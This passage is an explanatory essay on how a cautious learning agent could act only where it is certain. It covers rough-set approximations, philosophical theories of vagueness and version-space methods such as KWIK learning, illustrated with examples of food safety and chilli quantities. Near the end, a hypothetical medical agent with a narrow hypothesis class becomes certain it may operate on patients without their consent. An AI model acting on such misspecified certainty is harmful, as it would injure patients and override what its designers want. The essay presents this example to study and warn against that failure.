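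Such evidence is weak when few items have been tested. If the three red smooth foods in the table are a random sample of all red smooth foods, there would be a 5% chance that all three were edible even if 63% of all red smooth foods were inedible. With only one tested item, as in the green smooth granule, the inedible share could be 95% and there would still be a 5% chance of that item being edible. Reducing that share to 1% takes 299 tested items in the same granule, all of them edible. Each added yes-or-no feature also doubles the number of possible granules. Twenty such features allow 1,048,576 combinations, and testing 299 items for each would require more than 300 million tests.

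At the extreme, the agent could record every food's weight to the milligram. Each of the ten foods would then probably be alone in its granule, so the lower approximation would contain all seven edible items and the accuracy ratio would be 1. But hardly any new food would match a granule, so the agent would behave like the predictor that accepts only papayas identical to ones it has already seen. The accuracy ratio doesn't measure this failure to match new foods.

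Researchers who use rough sets often remove features rather than add them. A *reduct* is a minimal set of features that settles as many cases in the table as the full set does. In the car table, size and engine form a reduct for top speed. So do size and colour, although a car's colour doesn't affect its speed. With only eight cars, the table can't show which of engine and colour is relevant and which matches top speed by accident.

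Removing features can also make an agent less safe. Suppose the food table had a column for whether an item smells of almonds, which can be a sign of cyanide, and none of the ten foods had that smell. A column with the same value in every row never separates two objects, so no reduct includes it. Without the column, a red smooth item that smells of almonds matches items 1 to 3, and the agent accepts it. If the column had stayed, the agent would have abstained because the item would have been a new combination. Similarly, the simplest rule for burritos left out "not poisonous" because no burrito in the examples was poisoned. An agent that has to be careful with unfamiliar things should keep columns that made no difference in the past, even though each one reduces the number of matches.

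### From the table to new cases

Matches that use every feature are safe but rare. In a companion paper, *Rough sets* (2007), Pawlak and Skowron treat the table as a sample from a larger world and observe that patterns made from complete records are usually too specific, so they apply directly to very few new objects. They instead look for shorter patterns that use some of the features, keep those that the sample supports well, and settle conflicts between them by a procedure such as voting.

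In the food table, the shorter pattern "smooth" fits four items, all edible, and the shorter pattern "white" fits two, both inedible. A white smooth item has no granule, but it fits both patterns, and they give it opposite labels.

*Introduction to Rough Sets*, a set of lecture slides by Skowron (2016), gives one way to decide. The strengths of the matching rules in favour of membership add up to w₊, and the strengths of those against add up to w₋. The designer picks two thresholds, ω and θ. If neither total exceeds ω, there is too little evidence either way, and the item goes to the boundary region. If w₊ exceeds ω and is at least θ greater than w₋, the item counts as a sure case. If a rule's strength is the number of items that support it, the white smooth item has w₊ = 4 and w₋ = 2. With ω = 2, the agent eats the item if θ = 2 but abstains if θ = 3, because w₊ is only 2 greater than w₋.

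The table doesn't determine whether θ should be 2 or 3, and both white foods in it were inedible. The two-line proof no longer applies, because the agent is accepting something that belongs to no granule. Any assurance it has comes from how well such rules have worked on new cases.

There is some evidence that rules derived from lower approximations can work fairly well. The 1995 article by Pawlak and colleagues describes their use in surgery for duodenal ulcers. Researchers started with the records of 122 patients, reduced 11 preoperative features to five, and derived 44 rules from the lower approximations of the good and bad outcomes. When they applied the rules to 70 new patients, the share of good results rose from 82% to 93%. Such rules have no exceptions in the table they were derived from, but about 7% of the new patients still did not have a good result.

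In most uses of the theory, a program finds patterns in records and people decide what to do with them. Pawlak and Skowron list machine learning, pattern recognition and expert systems among the most important fields for the theory, but not the safety of learning agents. The table of contents of *Foundations of Rough Set Theory* (Banerjee, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) lists chapters on logic, topology, data reduction and granular computing, but has no entry on the safety of learning agents. Using the lower approximation to decide where an agent may act therefore extends the theory, and no body of experiments on agents supports this use.

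### Allowing for noise

The strict definition is very sensitive to mistakes in the table. One mislabeled edible food removes its whole granule from the lower approximation, however large the granule is, and large granules are the most likely to contain a mistake. If 1% of labels are wrong at random, a granule of 299 edible foods has only a 5% chance of containing no wrong label. The agent would probably lose the granule for which it had the best evidence and keep the one with a single green item.

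The usual response is to tolerate a limited share of exceptions. It relies on the *rough membership* of an object, which is the fraction of its granule that falls under the concept:

μ(x) = |G(x) ∩ X| / |G(x)|

For the ten foods, this is 1 for the red smooth granule, 0.75 for the red rough one, 0 for the white one and 1 for the green one. Wojciech Ziarko introduced the approach in 1993 in *Variable precision rough set model*, which is meant for classification with uncertain or imprecise information. In the form Skowron gives, the designer chooses a precision π above 0.5 and at most 1. The lower approximation then contains every object with μ(x) ≥ π, and the upper approximation contains every object with μ(x) > 1 − π. Setting π to 1 restores Pawlak's original definitions.

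With π at 0.9, nothing changes for the ten foods. With π at 0.75, the red rough granule enters the lower approximation. The agent now accepts eight items, including item 7, so its coverage doubles to 80% and one in eight of the foods it accepts is inedible. The boundary region is now empty, so the accuracy ratio rises from 0.5 to its maximum of 1, even though the agent is no longer sound.

Whether this is an improvement depends on why item 7's label differs from its neighbours'. If the label is a clerical error, the relaxed rule has recovered four good foods, including item 7. If item 7 is poisonous, the strict rule was right to exclude the granule. The fraction is 0.75 in both cases, so the designer needs other evidence about how often the labels are wrong.

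The choice of threshold also reflects a view about which mistakes matter. Wong and Ziarko proposed a probabilistic version in 1986, which Pawlak and colleagues compared with the original theory two years later. In this version, an object belongs to the lower approximation if more than half of its granule falls under the concept. This picks the likelier answer, which is sensible when both kinds of error do equal harm, but not when one of them is eating something poisonous. Katzberg and Ziarko (1996) generalised the variable-precision model to asymmetric bounds, so a designer can demand a higher share for accepting a food than for refusing one. Yao and colleagues justify probabilistic thresholds with decision theory, deriving them from the harm each possible mistake would do.

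They also describe a graded version that counts exceptions instead of measuring their proportion. An object is accepted if at most n members of its granule fall outside the concept. With n = 1, the red rough granule is accepted, as it is when π is 0.75. But a granule consisting of one inedible item would also be accepted, because its only member counts as the one allowed exception. A fixed allowance is only reasonable for granules much larger than the allowance.

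Thresholds on the share of exceptions have the opposite limitation: they have no effect on small granules. If π is 0.9, a granule needs at least ten members to contain an exception and still pass, so the relaxed and strict rules are identical for smaller granules. A lone green item has a rough membership of 1, while a granule with 99 edible foods out of 100 has 0.99, so a single observation ranks above 99 successes in 100. Variable precision therefore protects well-tested granules from noise but does not solve the problem of thin evidence. A designer could also require a minimum number of objects in each granule. With a minimum of three and π at 0.9, the agent would accept only items 1, 2 and 3, and it would still eat the poisonous item 11.

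## Vague concepts and borderline cases that no data settles

The agent ate item 11 because its table had no column for poison, and a chemical test would have prevented the mistake. Other cases stay unsettled no matter how much the agent measures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* gives the example of a two-headed man who loses one head. People can agree on what happened to him and still not know whether he was decapitated, because nobody who uses the word has ever had to decide.

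The entry calls this an *absolute borderline case*, meaning one that no possible inquiry could settle. A *relative borderline case* is one that a particular method leaves open. For instance, people may be unable to tell by looking whether a boy is obese, but his mother can calculate his body mass index, and a value over 30 counts as obese. Cases in the boundary region of a rough set are relative borderline cases, because the region depends on which features are in the table.

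A relative borderline case can look absolute. Anyone can find where a snake's tail begins by tracing down from the rib cage, though the question sounds as if it has no answer. An agent that is too quick to attribute its uncertainty to a word's vagueness will stop looking for a measurement that would have settled the matter. One that never does so will keep measuring cases like the two-headed man, which no measurement can settle. Absolute cases are most likely among unfamiliar things, because people leave their criteria undeveloped until they need them, so an agent that can make new things will probably meet many.

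### The sorites paradox

Vague words also give rise to an ancient puzzle, usually credited to the Greek philosopher Eubulides, called the *sorites* after the Greek word for a heap. The Stanford entry states it for "child", in the sense of an immature human being:

1. A one-day-old human being is a child.
2. If a human being is a child at n days old, that human being is still a child at n + 1 days old.
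3. So someone who is 36,500 days old is still a child.

The conclusion can't be right, since 36,500 days is about a hundred years. The first premise is plainly true and the reasoning is ordinary mathematical induction, so the second premise seems to be false. But if it is false, standard logic implies that some person is a child on one day and not on the next, which is also hard to believe.

Suppose a cautious agent starts with clear examples of children and also accepts anyone whose age is within a day of someone it has already accepted. Each extension looks harmless, but together they lead it to classify everyone as a child. The agent has to stop somewhere, and philosophers disagree about what makes one stopping point better than another.

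### Three accounts of "surely"

According to *supervaluationists*, a vague word has an unfinished meaning that people could complete in several ways. *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (Fine, 1975) illustrates this with an invented word, "nice". A number is nice if greater than 15 and not nice if less than 13. The definition leaves 13, 14 and 15 open, and no fact about these numbers would settle whether they are nice. A *precisification* is a way of making the word precise without changing the verdicts it already gives. On Fine's account, a vague sentence is true if true on every admissible precisification and false if false on every one.

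Suppose the admissible cut-offs for "child" run from the twelfth birthday to the eighteenth. A ten-year-old is then surely a child, because every cut-off agrees, while a fifteen-year-old is neither surely a child nor surely not one. (An agent can similarly check whether all the hypotheses that fit its data agree, but those are rival guesses about one true concept.) The second premise of the sorites is false, because every cut-off creates a last day of childhood. However, no single day is the last on all of them. Supervaluationists therefore accept that there is a last day of childhood but deny that any particular day is definitely the last. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* notes that this strains intuition.

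Fine's main argument for the view concerns *penumbral connections*, which are logical relations between borderline claims. Imagine a blob of paint on the border between pink and red, in a range where every shade is one or the other. "The blob is pink" and "the blob is red" are both unsettled. But "it is pink or red" is true and "it is pink and red" is false, because any way of making the two words precise puts the blob under exactly one of them. An agent told to collect everything that is pink or red can therefore take the blob, but an agent told to sort pink things and red things into separate boxes has to leave it alone. Fine has since proposed a different approach in *The possibility of vagueness* (2015), but an adequate theory still has to explain examples like the blob.

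*Epistemicists* hold that "child" has a sharp boundary that nobody can discover. Timothy Williamson, who defended this view in *Vagueness* (1994), argued that the boundary depends on how a whole community is disposed to use the word, in ways too complicated for anyone to trace. Knowledge also requires a *margin for error*, meaning that someone can know a case falls under the concept only if all the cases almost like it do too. Suppose that childhood ends after day 5,000, at about 13 years and 8 months. Someone who calls a 5,000-day-old a child is right only by luck, because a person one day older would have looked the same and not been a child.

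On this account, "surely a child" means "knowably a child". Every case in the certain region is classified correctly, because nobody can know something false, and the region stops short of the real boundary. Epistemicism also preserves the assumption, which Rivest and Sloan made for their learner, that a concept has a correct answer for every case, but no teacher could supply that answer near the boundary. Critics complain that the view makes too much unknowable: the boundary, the full pattern of use that fixes it, and the function from use to boundary.

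*Degree theorists* let truth run from 0 to 1 instead of requiring every claim to be either true or false. Suppose the truth of "this person is a child" falls steadily from 1 on the twelfth birthday to 0 on the eighteenth, about 2,190 days later. Under a standard rule from the logician Jan Łukasiewicz, an "if–then" claim falls short of 1 by however much truer its "if" part is than its "then" part. Each step in the sorites is then about 0.9995 true, which explains why people accept it, but more than two thousand small losses add up to a false conclusion. "Surely a child" could mean true to degree exactly 1, which holds until the twelfth birthday, or to degree at least 0.9, which holds for about seven months longer.

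Those numbers are hard to justify, and the point where the degree first drops below 1 is another sharp line. The philosopher Mark Sainsbury objected to replacing one artificial boundary with infinitely many, saying that "you do not improve a bad idea by iterating it". The blob of paint is a further problem, because degree theorists usually give an "or" claim the degree of its truer half. If "pink" and "red" each have degree 0.5, so does "pink or red", and an agent with a threshold of 0.9 would refuse to collect the blob even though it has to be one or the other.

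A degree can instead be a probability, as the mathematician Émile Borel proposed in 1907. *Vagueness* (Égré, 2026), an overview for cognitive scientists, illustrates this with "tall". The threshold varies from one use of the word to the next, following a bell curve centred on 180 cm with a standard deviation of 5 cm. A man of 180 cm then counts as tall with probability 50%, and a man of 190 cm with probability 97.7%. No height reaches 100%, so an agent that insisted on certainty would never call anyone tall. Requiring 99% sets the cutoff at 191.6 cm, and requiring 99.9% raises it to 195.5 cm.

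Égré finds that trained image classifiers also require a choice, where someone sets the threshold for a label partly according to what is useful.

An agent that abstains in the whole middle area may not need to know which account is right, since all three can place the same fifteen-year-old in that area. The accounts differ on what happens if the agent acts anyway. An epistemicist would say the agent was gambling and might be wrong, while a supervaluationist would say there was no fact for it to get wrong. They also differ on combined claims such as "pink or red", and there the choice of theory changes how much the agent can do.

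### Whether the certain region has a sharp edge

If the admissible cut-offs for "child" start exactly at the twelfth birthday, a person is surely a child one day and not surely a child the next. This is hardly more believable than a last day of childhood. *Higher-order vagueness* is vagueness about where the borderline cases begin. Twilight lies between day and night, for example, but nobody can say exactly when twilight starts. In Fine's example, Herbert is a borderline case of baldness. His friend James has slightly less hair and may be a borderline case of a borderline case.

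Pawlak's rough sets do not allow for higher-order vagueness. The lower approximation, lower(X), contains an object x when its whole granule G(x), the objects with the same recorded features, lies inside the concept X. Every object in G(x) has the same granule, so if x passes this test, they all do. The whole of G(x) then lies inside lower(X), so x is also in lower(lower(X)). Requiring certainty about certainty therefore excludes no further objects. In the table of ten foods, the lower approximation was items 1, 2, 3 and 10, and applying the definition again returns the same four items. Skowron and Swiniarski (2005) note that Pawlak's approximations and boundary region are crisp sets, which do not meet the condition of higher-order vagueness.

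The proof needs indiscernibility to be transitive, meaning that if x matches y and y matches z, then x matches z. Similarity often isn't transitive. A person can see no difference between neighbouring shades in a long row and still easily tell the two ends apart.

Take the whole numbers from 0 to 100 and call two numbers similar if they are at most one apart. Let the concept be "at most 50", and accept a number only if it and all the numbers similar to it fall under the concept. The number 50 fails because 51 is similar to it, so the certain region is {0, …, 49}. Applying the same test to that region removes 49, because 50 is no longer in it. Each application removes one more number:

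| Times applied | Surely at most 50 | Surely above 50 | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 50 | 51 to 100 | none |
| 1 | 0 to 49 | 52 to 100 | 2 numbers |
| 2 | 0 to 48 | 53 to 100 | 4 numbers |
| 10 | 0 to 40 | 61 to 100 | 20 numbers |
| 50 | only 0 | none | 100 numbers |
| 51 | none | none | all 101 |

After 51 applications, even 0 is no longer surely at most 50, although it is as clear a case as there could be.

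Mahoozi and Mormann (2016) show in *Not Much Higher-Order Vagueness in Williamson's 'logic of clarity'* that this is the same operation as "clearly" in Williamson's simplest formal model. In that model, a claim is clearly true in a situation if it is true in every situation within a fixed distance α, the margin for error, which is 1 here. With a margin of 5, each application would remove five numbers, and nothing would be left after 11 applications. They also prove that higher-order vagueness stops at the second order if the boundary is defined more narrowly, as the cases whose neighbours are all unclear too. This limits the layers of borderline cases, but repeated applications of "clearly" still shrink the certain region.

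Each level of certainty protects an agent against one more error. Suppose the limit is 50 and the agent reads the number from a gauge that can be off by one. If it accepts readings only up to 49, the true number is never above 50. If the limit itself may also be off by one, the agent should accept readings only up to 48, which amounts to being certain that it is certain. A designer who can name two such errors has a reason to require two levels, but nobody has a reason to require infinitely many, because the agent could then never act.

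The shrinking stops if there is a gap in the chain of similar cases. Suppose the only numbers were 0 to 20 and 80 to 100. The number 20 would then have no similar number outside the concept, so the certain region would stay at {0, …, 20}. There may be gaps like this between kinds of ordinary things, but an agent that can make anything in between can close them.

### Disputes about repeated certainty

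Williamson accepts that something can be clear without being clearly clear, and given the margins he has little choice. In the number example, a number is sure if it is surely at most 50. If a number is surely sure, its neighbours are sure. So if every sure number were also surely sure, the sorites would return for "surely", because 0 is sure, so 1 would be sure as well, then 2, and eventually 100.

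Bobzien, in *If it's clear, then it's clear that it's clear, or is it?*, questions the margin for error instead. Many people hear a contradiction in saying that Tallulah is clearly tall but that it is unclear whether she is clearly tall. Bobzien describes a notion of clarity that fits this reaction, on which anything with a trace of unclarity is not clear. "Clear", "clearly clear" and all the higher levels then have the same boundary, and nobody can tell at any point that the clear cases have ended. This view is consistent, but an epistemicist who adopts it has to give up at least one of Williamson's assumptions, such as the margin for error principle that if someone is clearly tall, anyone very slightly shorter is also tall.

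The choice matters to an agent because each view makes a different part of its job difficult. Bobzien's certain region holds however many times it is checked, but no procedure can find its edge. Williamson's margins give a procedure, but only if the agent already has a set to apply them to. In the number example, that set was {0, …, 50}. Nobody can supply the true set for "child", so the agent has to start with a set that people have good reason to think lies inside the true one.

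Some philosophers think the problem of higher-order vagueness is mistaken. Wright (2010) argues in *The Illusion of Higher-Order Vagueness* that it comes from misunderstanding ordinary vagueness. Other skeptics point out that speakers don't talk about borderline borderline cases. Defenders reply that speakers also avoid repeating "million", even though the repetition only makes an expression confusing, not meaningless.

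Fine noted that if the levels came to an end, putting enough "definitely"s in front of any vague sentence would produce a perfectly precise sentence that implies the original. This would be an ideal instruction for a cautious agent, but Fine saw several problems. People might not be able to say how many "definitely"s it takes, and their intuitions seem to run out after the second or third. The method can also lose penumbral connections, since the blob is definitely pink or red but neither definitely pink nor definitely red. Another difficulty is that in the number example, the process becomes stable only when the sentence is true of nothing.

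Philosophers also disagree about where the levels could end. Williamson argued in 1999 that every sentence is precise at the first order, precise at the second, or vague at every order. *Can Vagueness Cut Out At Any Order?* finds the argument unpersuasive, which leaves open whether a word could be vague at the third order and precise at the fourth.

### A line the agent can defend

Any rule an agent can follow will put a line somewhere. An agent that treats people as children up to day 4,380 of their lives will treat them differently on day 4,381, though nobody thinks the extra day matters. The line looks arbitrary, and if "child" has no sharp boundary, the agent also seems to be acting on a false belief about what the word means.

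The philosopher Diana Raffman distinguishes a boundary from a permissible stopping place. A competent speaker who goes through a series of ages from 90 down to 50, saying whether each is old, has to stop saying "old" before reaching 50, but may stop at 70, 67, 65 or 63.5. Each choice is arbitrary, and someone who stops at 67 can't accuse someone who stops at 65 of a mistake. If "old" had a real boundary, at least one of them would be wrong. An agent can therefore stop at a particular place without claiming to have found a boundary.

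Even when no data settles where a vague word's boundary lies, there can be reasons to draw it in a particular place. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people judge a way of making a word precise by how simple and fruitful it is and how much established usage it keeps, not by whether it is true. Defining "child" as "under eighteen", for example, gives a rule that is easy to state and apply, and it leaves the clearest cases unchanged. Someone who adopts this definition for a special purpose doesn't have to believe that "child" literally means "under eighteen", and can avoid the charge of misusing the word by admitting that the definition departs from ordinary usage.

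This freedom is less comforting when a mistake could be deadly. The same entry gives the example of a ferry that is a borderline case of "seaworthy". Anyone who accepts that the ferry is borderline admits to not knowing that it is seaworthy, and so is not free to believe that it is. An agent deciding whether passengers should board has reason to stop saying "seaworthy" before reaching the borderline cases, whereas Raffman's speaker may stop saying "old" anywhere among them because little depends on it.

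Critics of Raffman reply that the range of permissible stopping places is itself vague, so the agent can't know exactly where the middle begins. It can still stop well short of any doubtful case. In the number example, if an agent accepts only numbers up to 30, they all still qualify after 20 levels of "surely", and the agent can defend that choice without knowing how many levels there are. However, it refuses 20 of the 51 numbers that fall under the concept. For the ferry, the choice can also rest on an estimate of risk, which is less vague than the word "seaworthy". An owner who keeps the ferry in port whenever its estimated chance of sinking exceeds one in a million has a reason to give the passengers, even if nobody ever settles what the word means.

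## Acting only when every surviving hypothesis agrees

A supervaluationist counts someone as surely a child if they are a child under every admissible cut-off for "child". A learner can apply a similar test to its hypotheses about a concept that has a correct answer in every case. It drops each hypothesis that misclassifies an example, and accepts a new case only if all the remaining hypotheses accept it. Pawlak's lower approximation is sound only for the objects in its table, but this test can accept unlabelled cases and still be provably sound.

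The *version space* consists of the hypotheses in the class that agree with every example so far. The certain region is the set of cases that every hypothesis in the version space labels positive. Cases that all of them label negative certainly fall outside the concept. The boundary region contains the cases on which the hypotheses disagree.

Suppose the kitchen's owner likes burritos with 3 or 5 grams of chilli powder but finds 1 gram too bland and 9 grams too hot. The agent's hypothesis class contains every interval, meaning every unbroken range of amounts. An interval survives the four tastings if it contains 3 and 5 but not 1 or 9. Every surviving interval contains all amounts from 3 to 5, so that range is the certain region. None contains 1 or less, or 9 or more. Amounts between 1 and 3 or between 5 and 9 are in some surviving intervals but not others, so they form the boundary region.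 The agent may therefore use 4 grams, which nobody has tasted, but not 6.

The rule is sound because the true concept is in the version space. It is in the hypothesis class by realisability, and it agrees with every correctly labelled example. So if every hypothesis in the version space accepts a case, the true concept accepts it too.

This argument holds wherever the case came from. Four grams is fine whether a customer ordered it, a rival cook suggested it as a trap, or the agent picked it out of a million options. The guarantee is pointwise, unlike the one for the papayas, which covered only the average over fruit from one market. This makes requiring agreement attractive for an agent that designs its own cases. The examples can also come from anywhere, as long as their labels are right. The agent would learn nothing from ten more tastings between 3 and 5 grams, but it wouldn't be misled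 by them either.

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, proved that no other rule can accept more cases and still be certain of making no errors. Suppose an agent also accepts 6 grams. The interval from 3 to 5 fits all four tastings and leaves out 6, so if that interval is the true concept, the agent is wrong. The same applies to any case on which two surviving hypotheses disagree, because either answer is wrong under one of them. El-Yaniv and Wiener also point out that the usual engineering method, which acts when a confidence score clears a threshold, does not produce this optimal rule.

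The agent doesn't have to list the surviving hypotheses, even though there are infinitely many intervals. El-Yaniv and Wiener's method adds the new case to the examples with one label, checks whether any hypothesis still fits, and then repeats the check with the other label. If 4 grams is labelled bad, no interval fits, because any interval that contains 3 and 5 also contains 4. So 4 grams must be good. For 6 grams, some interval fits either way, so the agent abstains. The method also works efficiently for linear classifiers, which separate two groups of points with a straight line or its equivalent in more dimensions. The agent only has to check whether such a boundary exists for each of the two labellings.

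### Learners that know what they know

Rivest and Sloan's learner, which answers "Yes", "No" or "I don't know", was an early use of the version space to rule out mistakes. But they faced far too many hypotheses to track. In their tax example, a person has seven yes-or-no attributes, such as being in college or having an income below $1,900, so there are 2^128 ways to divide people into dependents and others.

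Their teacher therefore splits the definition into seven lines, each of which joins two simpler conditions with "and" or "or". No line has more than about 700 candidates, so the learner can keep a list of all those that fit the examples. One of the lines is "under 19 or in college". Suppose that among the adults in the examples, the students all had incomes below $1,900 and nobody else did. "Under 19 or income below $1,900" then fits equally well and stays on the list. When the learner meets a 20-year-old student who earns $5,000, the two candidates disagree and it answers "I don't know". Rivest and Sloan note that the learner can also identify which line caused the disagreement, so it can go back to the teacher for more examples of that line alone. While learning later lines, it skips any example on which the candidates for an earlier line disagree, so that uncertainty about one line doesn't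 spread to the next.

The program's "Yes" and "No" answers are correct wherever the case came from, but the guarantee that it will rarely answer "I don't know" holds only on average, over cases from the same distribution as the examples. If an agent designs its own cases, the program might answer "I don't know" to most of them.

Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, proposed a framework without this restriction. They assume an adversary who picks the true concept from the class and then picks every case, one at a time. For each case the learner must either answer accurately or say "I don't know", after which it sees the correct answer. A run fails if any answer is inaccurate, and the probability of failure must stay below a chosen δ. The total number of "I don't know"s must also stay below a limit fixed in advance.

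For a finite hypothesis class H with noise-free labels, the limit is |H| − 1, and the learner that reaches it simply follows the agreement rule:

1. The learner says "I don't know" only when at least two surviving hypotheses disagree.
2. It then sees the correct label, which contradicts at least one of them, so each "I don't know" removes at least one hypothesis.
3. The true concept always survives, so the learner can remove at most |H| − 1 hypotheses.

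If the owner measures chilli only in whole grams, eight intervals survive the four tastings, because they can start at 2 or 3 and end at 5, 6, 7 or 8. The proof shows that the agent will say "I don't know" at most seven more times. The actual maximum is four, because the agent is still unsure only about 2, 6, 7 and 8 grams.

Li and colleagues illustrate the bound with a bar. One of the regulars starts a fight whenever he is there, unless a certain peacemaker is there too, and the owner has to predict fights without knowing who these two people are. With 20 regulars, there are 1,048,576 possible groups on any evening, and an owner who merely memorised what each group did might have to say "I don't know" once for each. An owner who knows that the rule depends on one troublemaker and one peacemaker can instead compare the 380 hypotheses about who they are, and say it at most 379 times.

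The framework grew out of research on agents that explore. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, an agent repeatedly crosses a network of roads without knowing what each road costs. If it guesses the missing costs after its first trip, it may keep taking a route that costs 13 and never find the one that costs 12. An agent that knows which costs it doesn't know will try the unfamiliar road and find out. In a kitchen with poisons, the learner can identify what it doesn't know in the same way, but a cautious agent must avoid trying the unfamiliar thing, so it has to get the answer from somebody who already knows.

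Predictions can also be probabilities. In *Reliable prediction*, jessicat (2016) imagines 100 experts who forecast how a person would answer a question. At least one of them forecasts well. If all the experts with a good record so far give nearly the same probability, the learner reports it. Otherwise, it asks the person and uses the answer to update the experts' scores. Over time, the bad experts either start to forecast well or stop being counted.

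### Unanimous answers about geography

In *Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision with Application to Learning Semantic Mappings*, Khani, Rinard and Liang (2016) extended the rule to answers more complicated than yes or no. They applied it to semantic parsing, which turns a question in ordinary words into a formal database query. Their program learned from pairs of questions and queries that didn't show which word produced which part of the query.

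Suppose the program has seen the queries for "cities in Iowa", "cities in Ohio" and "area of Iowa". It can work out the query for "area of Ohio" by subtracting the query for "cities in Iowa" from the one for "cities in Ohio" and adding the one for "area of Iowa". Every mapping from words to query parts that fits the three examples must give this answer, including mappings that are wrong about what "of" or "in" contributes.

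Infinitely many mappings may fit the examples, but the program had to compare only two of them. To see why two can be enough, suppose a customer knows only that rice and beans together cost $5. Rice might cost $1.37 and beans $3.63, or rice might cost $3.82 and beans $1.18. Two portions of each cost $10 on both price lists, but the price of rice alone differs. Two lists picked at random from all those that fit have zero chance of giving the same price for rice. So when two random lists give the same price for an order, every list that fits does too. Khani and colleagues proved the same for their mappings.

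Khani and colleagues tested the program on GeoQuery, a standard set of 880 questions about US geography, using 600 for training and 280 for testing. It found the right query parts for 70% of the test questions and the complete query for 59%, and it made no errors. The best parser of the time scored 91.1% on both precision and recall, but it couldn't guarantee that any particular answer was correct. They suggested running the two together, so that the cautious program could certify an answer when all its surviving hypotheses agreed.

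The proof's assumptions were false for these questions, as Khani and colleagues acknowledged, so the theorem did not guarantee the perfect score. The score covers about 165 complete queries, and a system with a true error rate of 1.8% would still have a 5% chance of making no errors on that many. The result is encouraging for a class of hypotheses that was only roughly right, but it is far weaker evidence than a proof.

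On artificial data, where the assumptions held, they compared the unanimous learner with an ordinary one that fits a single best mapping and abstains when its output looks doubtful. They searched for the training sets that were worst for each method. On some of these, the ordinary learner never reached 100% precision at any threshold, while the unanimous learner always did. Bad training examples could only make the unanimous learner abstain more often.

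The method can tolerate some wrong labels. If at most k labels are wrong, the learner keeps every hypothesis that contradicts no more than k of them. The true concept then survives, so the one-step proof still holds, but the certain region shrinks. Suppose one of the owner's four verdicts on chilli may be mistaken. An interval containing only 3 then survives, and so does one containing only 5, so the survivors don't all agree on any amount. If a further tasting at 4 grams were good, only 4 would become certain.

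### When the true concept is missing

Cooks keep food below about 5 °C or above about 60 °C because bacteria multiply quickly in between. Suppose an agent has learned that food is safe at 3 °C and at 65 °C, and its hypothesis class again contains only single intervals. Every surviving interval includes 35 °C, so the agent is certain that 35 °C is safe and stores chicken in a cupboard at that temperature. The class does not contain the true concept, which consists of two separate ranges, so agreement among the surviving hypotheses does not show that 35 °C is safe.

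More examples from fridges and hot plates would not help, because they fit the same intervals. The agent also won't ask about 35 °C, since it asks only when its hypotheses disagree. In the framework of Li and colleagues, the learner sees the correct answer only after it says "I don't know", so a mistake on which all the hypotheses agree can go uncorrected indefinitely. The framework also requires the limit on "I don't know"s to hold even when the true concept is outside the class, so an agent with the wrong class will stop asking questions just as an agent with the right one does.

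If someone tells the agent that food is unsafe at 35 °C, no interval fits the three facts and the version space is empty. The agent then knows that something is wrong, but not whether the class is too small or a label is mistaken. Taylor and colleagues want a learner to notice when the world contains patterns that none of its hypotheses can model, and to flag its predictions accordingly. An empty version space is one sign of this, but it can appear only after the agent has seen a case it would have got wrong.

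Realisability also fails when a feature is missing, as it was when the rough-set table failed to exclude the poisonous item 11. No interval of chilli amounts matches "good to eat", so a burrito with 4 grams of chilli and a dose of cyanide lies in the certain region.

One remedy is to use a larger class of concepts. If the agent also considers concepts made of two separate intervals, 35 °C falls in the boundary region and the agent asks. In the chilli example, however, a concept that contains only 3 grams and 5 grams now fits all four tastings, so 4 grams is no longer certain and the agent can make only the two burritos that the owner has already tried. Adding hypotheses can shrink the certain region or leave it unchanged, but it can't enlarge it, because all the earlier surviving hypotheses still have to agree. A designer who wants to be surer that the true concept is in the class may therefore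 have to accept an agent that does less.

Researchers have also studied *agnostic* learners, which do not assume that the true concept is in the class. In *Agnostic Selective Classification*, El-Yaniv and Wiener showed that, under a technical condition, a learner that can abstain on some cases can match the performance of the best hypothesis in the class on the rest. This guarantee is weaker than freedom from error, because the best hypothesis can itself be wrong. If the best single interval includes 35 °C, a learner that matches it still spoils the chicken. The strategy also requires finding the hypothesis that makes the fewest errors on the examples, which can take far too much computation when no hypothesis fits them all.

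Li and colleagues had left open the agnostic case, in which the hypothesis class can miss the truth by some amount. Szita and Szepesvári (2011) studied this case in *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning* and found that learning could be substantially slower, even on simple problems. According to Taylor and colleagues, the number of labels a person has to supply may grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, even for linear hypotheses. If the number doubled with each dimension, 30 dimensions would require more than a billion labels.

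### A class with every possible exception

A learner that chooses its own questions often needs far fewer than |H| − 1 of them. If half the surviving hypotheses predict "yes" to a question and half predict "no", either answer eliminates half of them. Ten such questions are enough for a thousand hypotheses. In the whole-gram version of the chilli example, the agent can find the right interval among the eight with three questions, starting by asking about 7 grams.

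A medical agent might have four hypotheses about what its designers want: more cancer, less cancer, more years of healthy life, or fewer years of healthy life. It asks whether removing a tumour is good. The designers say yes, which rules out "more cancer" and "fewer years of healthy life". It then asks whether killing everyone is good. The designers say no, which rules out "less cancer", since killing everyone would end cancer. Only "more years of healthy life" is left.

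Two questions were enough because somebody had already written a short list of hypotheses that included a sensible one. The choice of class also limited what the agent could learn. The designers may care whether patients consent to treatment, but none of the four hypotheses mentions consent. Once only one hypothesis survives, there is no other to disagree with it, so the agent would be certain that it may operate on people against their will whenever that makes them live longer in good health.

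A class rich enough to include consent, and everything else that might matter, tends to be hard to split. Take a rule h, and for each possible case z add the hypothesis

h_z(x) = the opposite of h(x) if x = z, and h(x) otherwise.

Each h_z is the rule with a single exception. Suppose there are a million possible recipes and h is the right rule. A question about recipe z removes only h_z, because all the other hypotheses agree with h there. After 999,000 answers, the agent still can't be sure of any of the remaining 1,000 recipes, because each is the exception under some surviving hypothesis. The class has 1,000,001 members, and the agent may have to say "I don't know" a million times, which is |H| − 1. Its certain region never contains an unlabelled recipe, so the agent is no more useful than the predictor that recognises only papayas it has already seen.

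El-Yaniv and Wiener used a similar class to show that their coverage guarantee could not be much better. Each hypothesis in the class accepts exactly one case, so each negative example rules out at most one hypothesis.

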